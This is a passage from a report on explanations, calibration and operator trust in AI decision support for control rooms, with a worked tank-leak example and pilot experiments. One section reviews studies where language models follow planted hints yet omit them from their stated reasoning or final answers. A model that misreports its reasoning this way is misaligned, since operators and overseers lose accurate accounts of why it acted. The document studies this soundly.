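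A contrast explains why the system recommended one action rather than another. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight air traffic controllers and argue that explanations should cover the alternatives the controller was considering. In the tank example, the operator may want to send a colleague to read the gauge before acting. A contrast could show that this would leave only 3 minutes to spare. The operator can check that figure and decide whether 3 minutes is enough.

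To give such an answer, the software needs the alternative the operator has in mind, which either the operator enters or the designers have to guess. One of ARTIMATION's displays placed a less efficient solution next to the recommended one. That comparison can show that the recommendation is better than the displayed alternative, but a third solution might be better than both.

### Options with evidence for and against

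Instead of defending a single recommendation, a system can set out several actions and the evidence on each. For the tank, the same advice might look like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the line now | The first transmitter shows a fall of 2 centimetres a minute. Flow into the line is slightly high. | The second transmitter is steady. The equipment would lose its cooling. |
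| Compare the flows at both ends first | The two transmitters disagree. There are 20 minutes left and isolation takes 5. | If the line leaks, the level drops another 10 centimetres in 5 minutes. |
| Switch to the backup supply and test the first transmitter | The equipment stays cool whether or not the line leaks. | The line may go on leaking during the test. |

Only this version so far shows the operator that the transmitters disagree. It does so because the designers included the second transmitter, not because a table is better than a chart. If they had left it out, the first option would look much stronger. The two readings that favour a leak would be weaker evidence if they shared a faulty signal cable, and the table does not show whether they do. Reading three options also takes longer than reading one.

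This approach resembles "evaluative AI", proposed by the computer scientist Tim Miller. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues describe it as giving people evidence for and against a range of options, instead of a recommendation they can only accept or reject. They expect this to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance because people have to use their own expertise to choose, but they do not test this. They name GridOptions, the tool in TenneT's control room, as an example of evaluative AI in use.

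#### How GridOptions works

TenneT runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. When a line is due to carry more power than it safely can, operators can pay power stations to change their output, or they can redirect the power by changing how lines connect inside substations. The second method costs little, but there are far too many possible arrangements for anyone to examine by hand. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version that covers nine substations and plans one day ahead. It generates options in five steps:

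1. The software calculates the load on each line for every relevant arrangement and every time step of the next day. It does this for the intact grid and for the loss of any single element, using a fast approximation.
2. It selects arrangements that stay within safe limits for long stretches of the day.
3. It combines these into plans for the whole day. Heavy line loading, frequent switching and complicated arrangements all add to a plan's cost. The software tries many random weightings of these costs and finds the cheapest plans for each.
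4. It groups the plans by the substations they use and picks a few from each group, such as the one with the lightest loading and the one with the least switching. About 20 to 30 plans remain.
5. It recalculates those plans with the more exact simulator that operators already use.

The dashboard lists the plans in a table. For each time step, operators see the highest line loading, the number of substations to change and how far the arrangement departs from the normal one. Values above warning thresholds appear in yellow and red. Operators can open the detailed results for each possible failure and see the switch positions at each substation. They can also compare any plan with the default, which keeps the substations in their normal arrangement all day.

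GridOptions therefore shows what each plan would achieve and how much switching it would take, but not why operators should choose a particular one. It also uses search and simulation rather than learning from data, so much of its evidence consists of calculations that operators can inspect.

#### What is known about its use

Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often reduce the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. This is a calculated effect of the plans and does not show that operators make better decisions with the tool.

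In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans rather than new plans every day, because the calculations took too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it. The software recalculated the effects of the listed plans each day, and the developers intended to revise the list less often, perhaps monthly, after discussing new plans with operators. Familiar plans are quicker to judge, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list.

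Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight TenneT operators during two half-shifts. The operators used GridOptions, which Koster describes as an early-stage tool, to compare its plans with their own judgement. Neither account reports how often operators followed a plan or whether it was a good choice. Jan Viebahn is the first author of the main paper on the tool, co-wrote the framework paper that presents it as evaluative AI, and was Koster's mentor at TenneT, so there is little independent evidence.

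Koster also saw an incident in which the load on a line rose to 120% of its limit although the forecast had shown no problem. The operator eventually found that a producer had declared an output of zero but was generating 70 megawatts. GridOptions takes its data from the forecasting software, so a forecast error like this one affects every plan on its list, and operators cannot detect it by comparing the plans.

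A list can also lack the best plan because the search did not find it. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of searching about 252,000 arrangements for one very congested day. An exact method found 83 distinct best trade-offs between line loading, switching and complexity. The best version of an evolutionary search, which repeatedly combines and alters promising plans, found nine of them. More importantly, the exact method found plans without overloads, some of which changed the arrangement only once, and the evolutionary search found no plans without overloads. Operators who saw only the evolutionary search's list could have concluded that overloads were unavoidable and paid power stations to change their output.

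The study covered a single day, used approximate power flows and did not test GridOptions itself. But it shows how a tool could determine whether the recommended action is the best one, the question raised by Fok and Weld's maze with three exits. An exact search can establish that no better plan exists within the stated limits, and operators can then concentrate on whether those limits and the forecast are right.

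Operators can also help decide what goes on the list. For *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed proposed grid arrangements to operators and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the software. These constraints should remove many impractical plans. But a constraint that reflects one operator's caution on one day could remove good plans for years, and later operators would not know about them.

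Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify two ways in which GridOptions falls short of evaluative AI. It does not show how uncertain its results are, and operators cannot enter their own plans for comparison. The second gap seems particularly important because an operator with a better idea has to test it in another program and never sees it next to the options on the screen.

### Reasons written by a language model

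A language model can write an explanation in ordinary sentences. In some designs, it produces both the recommendation and the reasons. In others, separate software makes the recommendation, and the language model receives the result along with some readings and writes an account of it. For the tank, the operator might see:

> The tank level is falling steadily and the flow into the cooling line is above normal, which is consistent with a leak in the line. Isolating the line now will protect the pump.

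A written explanation from a language model is easy to read and explains the recommendation as a colleague might. But it would read the same if a transmitter were sending faulty readings. The model can also give a reason that played no part in the recommendation, or leave out one that did. Such omissions can be harder to notice in a paragraph than in a step-by-step trace, where a missing step may leave a visible gap.

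The EXPLAIN Project recommends using the output of one explanation method to improve another, for example by turning an attribution chart into a short summary. This saves reading time, but any error in the chart carries over into the summary, where it is harder to spot. The guidebook also notes that operators often do not distinguish between the AI model and the software that explains it. They may therefore judge the advice by how well the explanation is written.

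Designers can make such text easier to check by including the instrument and time of each reading and linking each claim to its source. They can also give the language model access to the second transmitter. If the text then includes a disagreement between the two readings, the operator has good reason to doubt that there is a leak. Ordinary software could report the same disagreement by filling in a fixed phrase, with less risk of a mistake.

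### How much to show, and when

Any of these explanations can be too long to read in the time available. A common solution is to put a short statement on the main screen and show more detail to operators who ask for it.

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to the Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA), which recommends to the control tower at Alicante airport in Spain the order in which aircraft should use the single runway. One model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land. An optimiser then arranges the arrivals and departures so that the last aircraft finishes as early as possible.

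According to construal level theory in psychology, people think about distant things in general terms and near things in detail. Earlier researchers used the theory to design military information systems with six levels of detail, from a ten-second summary to a full record that takes more than an hour to absorb. The ISA team studied the controllers' tasks, shortened the reading times and dropped the levels that controllers did not need, leaving four.

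| Level | What the controller sees | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An overview of expected arrivals and departures | Less than 5 seconds |
| 2 | Each aircraft's place in the sequence and a short reason for any change | Less than 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data and steps that led to a change | Less than 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes, for review after the session | 1 to 5 minutes |

The designers expect controllers to use the second level most. Controllers move the pointer over an aircraft to see the phrase "Expected time to use the runway" and a time. If two aircraft swap places, the software also shows which one is now first. The software fills in fixed phrases, so controllers always find the same information in the same place. They click on the aircraft's number to see the steps behind a change.

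The short phrase is quick to read but explains little. The expected time is a result of the optimisation, so if the landing prediction is wrong, the order and the time will both be wrong but still agree. Controllers can find the error by comparing the time with the aircraft's position and their own experience of how long landing and taxiing take. The phrase also leaves out what caused the change, such as an arriving aircraft that slowed down.

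The controllers that Fennedy and colleagues interviewed also wanted control over the amount of detail. One suggested a "Why?" button that would display text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. Another thought keywords would be enough. One wanted explanations at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert, and several preferred to study the details after the event, for example during a radar playback.

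Seven of the eight said they would not need an explanation when the advice matched their own assessment. Skipping it saves time, but if the operator and the advisory system both mistake a faulty transmitter for a leak, their agreement gives the operator no reason to request an explanation. Information that could reverse the decision therefore belongs on the first layer, even if the reasons for the advice have to move to a lower one. For the tank, the first layer could read "Isolate line: level falling on transmitter 1, steady on transmitter 2".

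## Testing whether explanations and stated confidence are accurate

Any of these explanations can be inaccurate, and in more than one way. It may misdescribe how the system reached its recommendation, contain false statements about the plant, or come with a confidence figure that the system's record does not support. Developers have to test for these faults separately, because an explanation can be right in one respect and wrong in another. Suppose the advisory system recommends isolating the cooling line and gives a one-line reason:

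| Reason shown | What happened | Does it describe what the model did? | Is it true of the plant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The level is falling" | The model used the level reading, but transmitter 1 has drifted and the tank is full. | Yes | No |
| "The outlet flow is above normal" | The flow is above normal, but the model ignored it and reacted only to the level. | No | Yes |
| "The level is falling" | The model used the level reading. The level is falling because the equipment needs more water, and nothing leaks. | Yes | Yes |

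In the last row, the advice is wrong even though the reason is faithful and true. The table leaves out confidence because a single case cannot show whether a stated confidence of 90% is accurate. Advice given with 90% confidence should be wrong one time in ten, so only a long record of cases can test whether it is.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) takes this distinction from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg. Operators who call an explanation clear and sensible are rating its plausibility. Testing its faithfulness requires experiments on the model.

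### Four tests of faithfulness

#### Removing or altering an input

The tester records the model's output, removes or alters the input ranked most important in the explanation, and runs the model again. The tester then repeats this with an input given little weight in the explanation. If the explanation is faithful, the first change should affect the output more.

In the tank example, removing the level reading reverses the advice, but removing the flow reading does not. An explanation therefore passes the test if it names the level as the main reason and fails if it names the flow.

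*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) applies this test to language models that answer clinical questions. It deletes the text behind the medical concepts a model cited and checks whether the answer changes. A model can answer correctly while citing concepts that had no effect on its answer. This yes-or-no criterion is easy to interpret but coarse. For the tank, it would count the flow as irrelevant even though the flow raised the leak probability from 0.60 to 0.90.

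The test can also miss an important input when another input carries the same information. If the model receives readings from both level transmitters and they agree, removing either one may have little effect on its output, so the tester has to remove both together. Some alterations also produce combinations of readings that never occur in a plant, such as an empty tank with a normal outflow. The model's response to those reveals little about how it handles real readings.

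#### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this check for heat maps in 2018, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The tester generates an explanation, replaces the numbers the model learned in training with random ones, and generates the explanation again for the same input. Randomising the numbers removes what the model learned about leaks, so the explanation should change a great deal. If the bar for the level is still the longest, the chart probably reflects the data and not the model. The level may be the reading that moved most, for example.

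An explanation method that passes this check may still be wrong, because an explanation can depend on the model and still misdescribe it. The check also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which a plant that buys its advisory system may not have.

#### Stability under sensor noise

Instrument readings fluctuate slightly even when nothing in the plant changes. The tester reruns a recorded case perhaps a hundred times, each time adding random errors of the size the instruments normally make. If the leak probability stays near 0.90 but the chart alternates between level and flow as the main reason, operators should not rely on the chart.

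Testers need to record the model's outputs as well as the explanations, since the model may be unstable. Adelard warns that small amounts of noise can make an AI component's output oscillate on an otherwise constant signal. A faithful explanation of such a model would vary too. Explanations can also be stable but useless, as they would be if the software displayed "the level is falling" in every case.

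#### Predicting the output on changed inputs

Someone who understands why a model gave an answer should be better at predicting what it will do when the inputs change. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this by having a predictor, which can be a person or another AI model, look at the original input, the model's answer and a changed input, and predict the new answer. The predictor then receives the explanation and predicts again. The improvement in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped. If predictors get 70 of 100 answers right without it and 80 with it, their errors fall by a third, from 30 to 20.

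For numerical outputs, *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) has the predictor choose whether the result will rise by more than 5%, fall by more than 5% or change by less. In a control room version, the predictor could judge how the leak probability would change if the level reading were steady.

The result depends on which changed inputs the tester picks. Suppose the pump's power use always rises when the level falls. An explanation that wrongly names power use would then predict the model's output well until a test case changes one without the other. The result also depends on who makes the predictions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors, and a language model may pick up clues that an operator would overlook.

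These tests sometimes give conflicting results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that each test measures faithfulness indirectly and relies on its own assumptions, so conclusions about faithfulness vary across tasks and models. A vendor's claim that its explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor names the test it used.

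### The reasons language models write

Many language models now write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model generates the steps and the answer in the same way, word by word, and the answer does not have to follow from them. A chain of thought may therefore be an inaccurate record of how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like one. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) asks whether a chain of thought shows the rationale for a decision or merely makes the output more traceable.

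#### Planted hints

One way to test whether a model's explanation is accurate is to influence its answer deliberately and check whether its reasoning mentions the influence. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 language models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, and used another language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Written hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them.

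| Hint in the prompt | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% |

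The rate also ranged from 39.7% for the lowest-scoring model to 89.9% for the highest, with no strong relation to model size.

The final answers that users see mentioned the hint less often than the reasoning did. A rougher keyword count found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the information, although an answer may also omit it simply because it is short. Either way, an operator who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

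The expert and earlier-answer hints are the most relevant to control rooms. An operator might type "I think the line is leaking, what should I do?" If the assistant recommends isolating the line and cites only the level reading, the operator may take this as independent confirmation when it partly repeats their own opinion. Developers can test whether the opinion affects the recommendation by giving the assistant the same plant data with and without it.

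The percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. In a companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases three ways. The rate was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with keywords followed by a panel of language models, and 69.7% with the single stricter judge. For one model, two of the methods differed by more than 30 percentage points.

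In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted hints, such as a suggested answer, and showed that models followed them but left them out of their explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues asked for the answer without the reasoning, paraphrased the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler, as *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes. If the answer stays the same with filler, the model did not need the content of the reasoning. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that the faithfulness of explanations varied with the model and the dataset. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

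Each hint tests for only one known influence, so a model that mentions the professor may still leave out another influence on its answer. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes "silent error corrections", in which a model makes a mistake in its written reasoning and corrects it internally without changing the text.

#### Which steps matter

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's answer. They cut the reasoning off just before a step, let the model finish 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They then repeated this with the step included and took the difference between the two counts as the step's importance.

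In one geometry problem, the model's decision to recheck the setup had no effect on the chance that it would reach its final answer. A similar-looking step, in which it suspected an error in the position of one point, raised that chance from about 52% to 94%. In a small model's answers to mathematics problems, only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points.

Du and colleagues then had language models read the reasoning and pick out the steps that mattered. The best of these models scored about one-ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the measurements. Models trained specially for the task reached about half of that maximum on reasoning that led to wrong answers, but only 10 to 20% on reasoning that led to right ones. The study tested AI models on mathematics, so people reading about plant faults might do better. Still, the result is a reason to doubt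 that reviewers can pick out the decisive sentence just by reading.

In tests using the same method, only 15% of a small model's responses had any reasoning step that affected the answer when the prompt contained a hint, compared with 58% when it didn't. With a hint, the model had usually settled on its answer before it began reasoning.

#### Evidence that written reasons help

Written explanations carry some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used the prediction test and found that explanations from every model it examined improved other models' predictions of that model's answers, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation can be informative on average and still omit the decisive influence in a particular case.

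Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for the causes of odd responses in more natural material, mostly real chatbot conversations. Their software finds an odd response, edits the prompt and samples 30 new responses to see whether the oddity goes away. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 responses. The names of the function's inputs caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 responses after the software changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

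They then tested whether three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words helped an AI agent predict if a given edit would change a response. None made the agent's predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did, although all three had worked in earlier tests on models with deliberately implanted behaviours. Models trained to predict how edits would change their own responses did improve, including on kinds of prompts they had not practised on.

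As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, a developer who has the model does not need such predictions, because the developer can make the edit and run the model. An advisory system could do the same and show the operator the result as a counterfactual, instead of asking a language model what the advice depends on. It should run the model several times, because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes, the same model can give different answers and explanations for identical input.

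#### Tracing a nuclear model's internal activity

Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, studied the inner workings of a language model instead of testing its written reasons. Lee trained a small Google model, Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters, on question-and-answer pairs about boiling water reactors. Another language model had generated the 1,304 pairs from technical documents, and Lee kept a fifth for testing.

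Lee compared the activity of the artificial neurons in one late layer before and after training, and selected the six that had changed most. Lee then silenced them by setting their output to zero and scored the model's answers with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely the wording matches a reference answer. Training had raised the score from 0.027 to 0.150, and silencing all six neurons lowered it to 0.139. The model's answer about a station blackout, for example, no longer mentioned the steam-driven systems that keep the reactor supplied with water. Silencing neurons one at a time mostly had no statistically significant effect.

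Lee concludes that the knowledge is spread over a circuit of neurons, and sees the method as a path towards assuring AI for nuclear use. The evidence for that is weak. The drop of 0.011 is only about 9% of what training had added, so most of the improvement must come from elsewhere in the model. Lee reports no comparison with six randomly chosen neurons, which might also have lowered the score. Lee acknowledges that BLEU does not measure whether an answer is correct, and the experiment covered only one small model answering textbook questions. Lee also proposes a dashboard that shows operators which circuits are active, but even an accurate one would not help them find a faulty level transmitter.

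### Checking the statements about the plant

To check whether an explanation is true, a tester can split it into single claims and compare each with a source. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* adopts this method from research on long factual texts. A typical explanation for the tank contains at least three claims:

| Claim | Source to check it against |
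|---|---|
| The tank level is falling. | The second transmitter or the gauge on the tank |
| The flow into the cooling line is above normal. | The flow meter's record and its usual range |
| Isolating the line will protect the pump. | The plant drawings and a simulation |

The choice of source to check claims against matters more than how the explanation is split into claims. The claim about the level would match transmitter 1's record even if the transmitter were faulty. Comparing explanations with the system's own input data is worth doing for language models because it catches invented or miscopied readings, but it cannot catch false readings in that data.

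Splitting can also miss what an explanation leaves out. Every sentence about the tank may be true even though the explanation omits that the second transmitter is steady. Before reading each explanation, testers therefore need a list of the facts it should include.

### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the recommendations it makes with 90% confidence, 90% should turn out to be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises how far a system is from this. The tester groups recommendations by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

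ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of recommendations in group g, and N is the total. Suppose a system has made 300 recommendations:

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Share that were right | Gap | Weight | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 75% | 0.15 | 200/300 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 100 | 60% | 0 | 100/300 | 0 |

The expected calibration error is 0.10, all of it from the recommendations that operators are most likely to accept. An operator who believes the stated 90% confidence expects one error in ten, but the true rate is one in four. If an error causes a loss of 1,000 and a check exposes 80% of errors, the cost-benefit rule for checking gives an expected gain of 80 at the stated confidence and 200 at the true error rate. The operator will therefore skip a check that costs 100, even though it is worth making.

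A confidence figure can have a low calibration error without being useful. This system was right in 210 of 300 cases, or 70%. If it had stated 70% confidence every time, its error would have been zero, but the figure would not have helped anyone tell right advice from wrong.

A system can also be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in particular conditions. Suppose 80 of the 100 recommendations made with 60% confidence came during normal operation and 56 of them were right, while the other 20 came during instrument maintenance and only 4 were right. Overall accuracy would still be 60%, but accuracy during maintenance would be only 20%. Testers should therefore calculate the calibration error separately for each condition that matters. This requires more data, since even 100 cases leave the true accuracy uncertain by about ten percentage points in either direction.

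### Conditions outside the operating limits

Calibration is measured under past conditions, and a model can still give wrong answers with high confidence under new ones. *Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) explains that a model trained on certain faults cannot properly recognise a new kind. If the tank's model was trained only on leaks and normal operation, it has to classify a blocked inlet as one or the other.

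Developers therefore add detectors for unfamiliar data. Some measure how far current readings are from the nearest example in the training data. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance*, Walker, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) at Idaho National Laboratory tried this method on three and a half years of data from a pump and its motor at a nuclear plant. They trained models to predict the temperature of part of the motor, using periods when the water temperature changed by no more than 15°F across the system. They then tested the models on 972 readings from periods when it changed by more, so all the test cases were unfamiliar.

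Each prediction came with an interval that should have contained the true temperature 95% of the time. The intervals from a random forest, a common type of model, contained it in 43% of the cases closest to the training data and 4% of the farthest. The distance was the largest difference in any single reading, measured in standard deviations, so it could also show which reading was unusual. Another model's intervals contained the true temperature in nearly all the distant cases, but only because they were too wide to be useful. Walker and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence is not enough to support a decision and that users should also see the distance.

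A separate detector correctly flagged 94% of the readings as unfamiliar and missed some that were close to the training data. The test readings were deliberately extreme. A drifting level transmitter is harder to detect because its readings look just like those from leaks in the training data.

Adelard advises against relying heavily on such detectors, because they depend on the same training data as the model. It suggests narrower operating limits that can be monitored. For the tank, ordinary software could withhold advice whenever the two transmitters disagree, an instrument is under maintenance or the level is outside the tested range. The system would then give no advice in some situations where it might have helped, and its advice could still be wrong within the limits.

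### Prediction sets

Instead of one diagnosis with a confidence figure, a system can show a set of diagnoses that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The usual method, conformal prediction, uses past cases with confirmed causes that played no part in training:

1. For each past case, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true cause. A high score means the model did badly.
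2. Sort the scores. With n cases and an accepted error rate α, take the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and α = 0.10, this is the 90th lowest.
3. For a new case, include every cause whose score would be no higher than that.

If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every cause that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. When the model gives 0.55 to a leak, 0.35 to a faulty transmitter and 0.10 to higher water use, the operator sees "leak or faulty transmitter" and has a reason to read the second transmitter. When it gives 0.90 to a leak, the operator sees only "leak".

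The guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are poor, although the sets then become larger and less helpful. But it assumes exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new case are equally likely to have occurred in any order. Ageing sensors, a new operating mode or a change in how operators run the plant can violate this assumption. The guarantee can also fail when the true cause was never on the list, because no set can include it.

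The guarantee also applies to all cases together, not to each kind of fault separately. Suppose 100 new cases consist of 90 leaks and 10 faulty transmitters. If the sets miss the true cause in 4 of the leaks and 6 of the faulty transmitters, they still contain it in 90 cases, which meets the guarantee. But they contain it in only 4 of the 10 faulty-transmitter cases, where isolating the line would be a mistake. Developers can calculate a separate threshold for each cause if they have enough confirmed cases of each.

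The same ranking can set the threshold for an alarm about unfamiliar data. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) describes this design for a space launcher. A neural network learns to compress and rebuild normal sensor data, and the software raises an alarm when the rebuilding error is higher than nearly all the errors in past data. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a system that checks once a second could produce about 180 false alarms an hour. The launcher's designers found that simply counting flagged moments over a whole flight could produce too many false alarms, and operators who already face alarm floods would have the same problem.

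### When confidence can be read as a probability

Adelard warns that a model's confidence value is at best an approximation, and that nobody should interpret it as a probability or base reliability calculations on it. Developers produce these values by, for example, training the model to state one, using the strength of its output signal, or checking how stable the output is for similar inputs. None of these methods by itself connects the value to how often the system is right.

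Calibration on plant data can make that connection. If the system in the example has been right in 75% of the cases in which it stated 90%, the display can show 75%, and operators can treat that as a measured success rate for similar cases. The data must come from the same plant and software version, be separate from the training data, and cover the conditions in which operators will use the system. Someone must also have established the actual fault in each case. This is hardest for advice that operators refused, because they may never find out whether it was right.

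This addresses Adelard's warning only for frequent, familiar situations, and only until the plant or the model changes. It cannot address the warning for rare emergencies, which provide too few cases, or for safety calculations that require very low failure rates. For example, 300 recommendations without an error would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system's error rate was below about 1%, while Bye's figure for nuclear process control is around one in a million.

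## Experiments with controllers, pilots and plant operators

An accurate explanation may still fail to improve an operator's decisions. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give people advice in a realistic task and record what they do with it. Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so most of the studies closest to real control rooms have fewer than 50 participants, and several use students instead of operators.

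An experiment must also include some wrong advice to show whether explanations help operators refuse it. Suppose operators receive 20 recommendations about the tank, all of them right. An operator who accepts every one without looking scores 20, while one who checks carefully but mistakenly refuses one scores 19. If a faulty transmitter had caused two of the recommendations, the careless operator would have scored 18 and cut off the cooling twice unnecessarily. A study with only right advice can still measure speed, workload and under-reliance.

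### Pilots choosing where to divert

The clearest evidence on wrong advice comes from a study of pilots. When a flight cannot reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport, often quickly and with information from several sources. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, gave 32 airline pilots this task in a flight simulator, with a tablet beside it that compared nearby airports. Thirty of the pilots were first officers, and the median pilot had 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot used one of four versions of the tablet software, with eight pilots per version.

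| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | A table of airports with runway, weather, fuel and flight time |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table, with up to three recommended airports and colours for criteria that an airport barely meets or fails |
| Continuous support | The table, with colours for possible problems at each airport | The colours adjust to the type of emergency, with no recommendation |
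| Both | As in continuous support | As in recommendations |

The colours serve as an explanation because they show which criteria count against an airport. Pilots could also edit the criteria behind the recommendations.

Every pilot faced the same three situations in the same order. In the first, an engine failed after take-off from Geneva and the software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. The researchers intended this as good advice that would build some trust, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose that airport. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software recommended Casablanca, and 31 of the 32 pilots chose it, including seven of the eight without AI, because it was about ten minutes closer. The researchers had expected pilots to resist this recommendation because four pilots in a preparatory discussion had preferred to stay in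 Europe.

In the third situation, the software gave the misleading advice. Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing, and the software recommended Hanover. Hanover looked good on every criterion in the table, but the software had no traffic data, and other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover and fill the airport. Pilots could have avoided the mistake by asking about traffic, because those who asked learned that Hanover was running out of capacity. Zhang and colleagues counted it as over-reliance when a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic.

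| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Avoided Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

If recommendations made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between one pilot and six would occur about one time in 50 (p = 0.02). The risk was six times as high with recommendations, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below 1 to 39. The other two AI versions did not differ significantly from no AI, and with eight pilots per group, the gap between six and three could easily be due to chance.

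The right-hand column makes the case against recommendations look slightly weaker. Two pilots without AI avoided Hanover only because they preferred Berlin for other reasons, such as its being closer, and never discussed the traffic. Five pilots without AI thought of the missing factor, compared with two who had recommendations, and this difference could also be due to chance. On this measure, pilots with both kinds of support did as well as those without AI.

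Zhang and colleagues think the order of reasoning made the difference. A pilot who starts from the facts and works towards an airport may think of traffic along the way, whereas one who starts from a recommended airport looks for objections to it and tends to look for them in the table. The only two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of traffic had ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options. Time pressure cannot explain the over-reliance, because this was the least urgent of the three situations.

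The colours also made a good option, Berlin, look worse than it was. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the software marked in red. Pilots without AI dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many of those with the colours found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe, and one said that this was why they had looked at Hanover. The red mark was nevertheless true and faithful, since the runway was wet and the software did count that against Berlin.

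The experiment cannot show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanation, because no group received recommendations without colours. Each pilot also received only one misleading recommendation. Pilots who asked about the airline's preference heard that Hanover, Berlin and Düsseldorf were all acceptable, which may have made Hanover seem safer. But the researchers had told everyone that the AI considered only the information in the table, and most of the pilots with recommendations still missed the traffic.

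#### Speed and what the pilots wanted to know

Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. After the engine failure, pilots decided about 85 seconds sooner with recommendations alone than without AI, 99 seconds sooner with continuous support, and 119 seconds sooner with both. Only the last two differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05). In the medical emergency, pilots with both were about 82 seconds faster than pilots with recommendations alone, though this difference fell just short of significance. Many pilots with both had already picked Casablanca as a fallback during normal flight, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots without such a plan had to check the recommendation first. In the airport closure, decision times were similar in all groups.

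In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was a quick overview of information they now have to collect from several places. Seventeen asked what the figures included, for example whether the fuel remaining at an airport counted the final reserve. Only three asked why the software had recommended a particular airport. These pilots mostly wanted to understand the data, which they could then combine with their own knowledge.

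Some pilots edited the criteria until the software recommended the airport they already favoured, then took this as confirmation. It was weak confirmation because they had edited the criteria to get that result. One pilot tried this and failed, which led him to reconsider the decision, a better use of the feature.

### Controllers with and without a heat map

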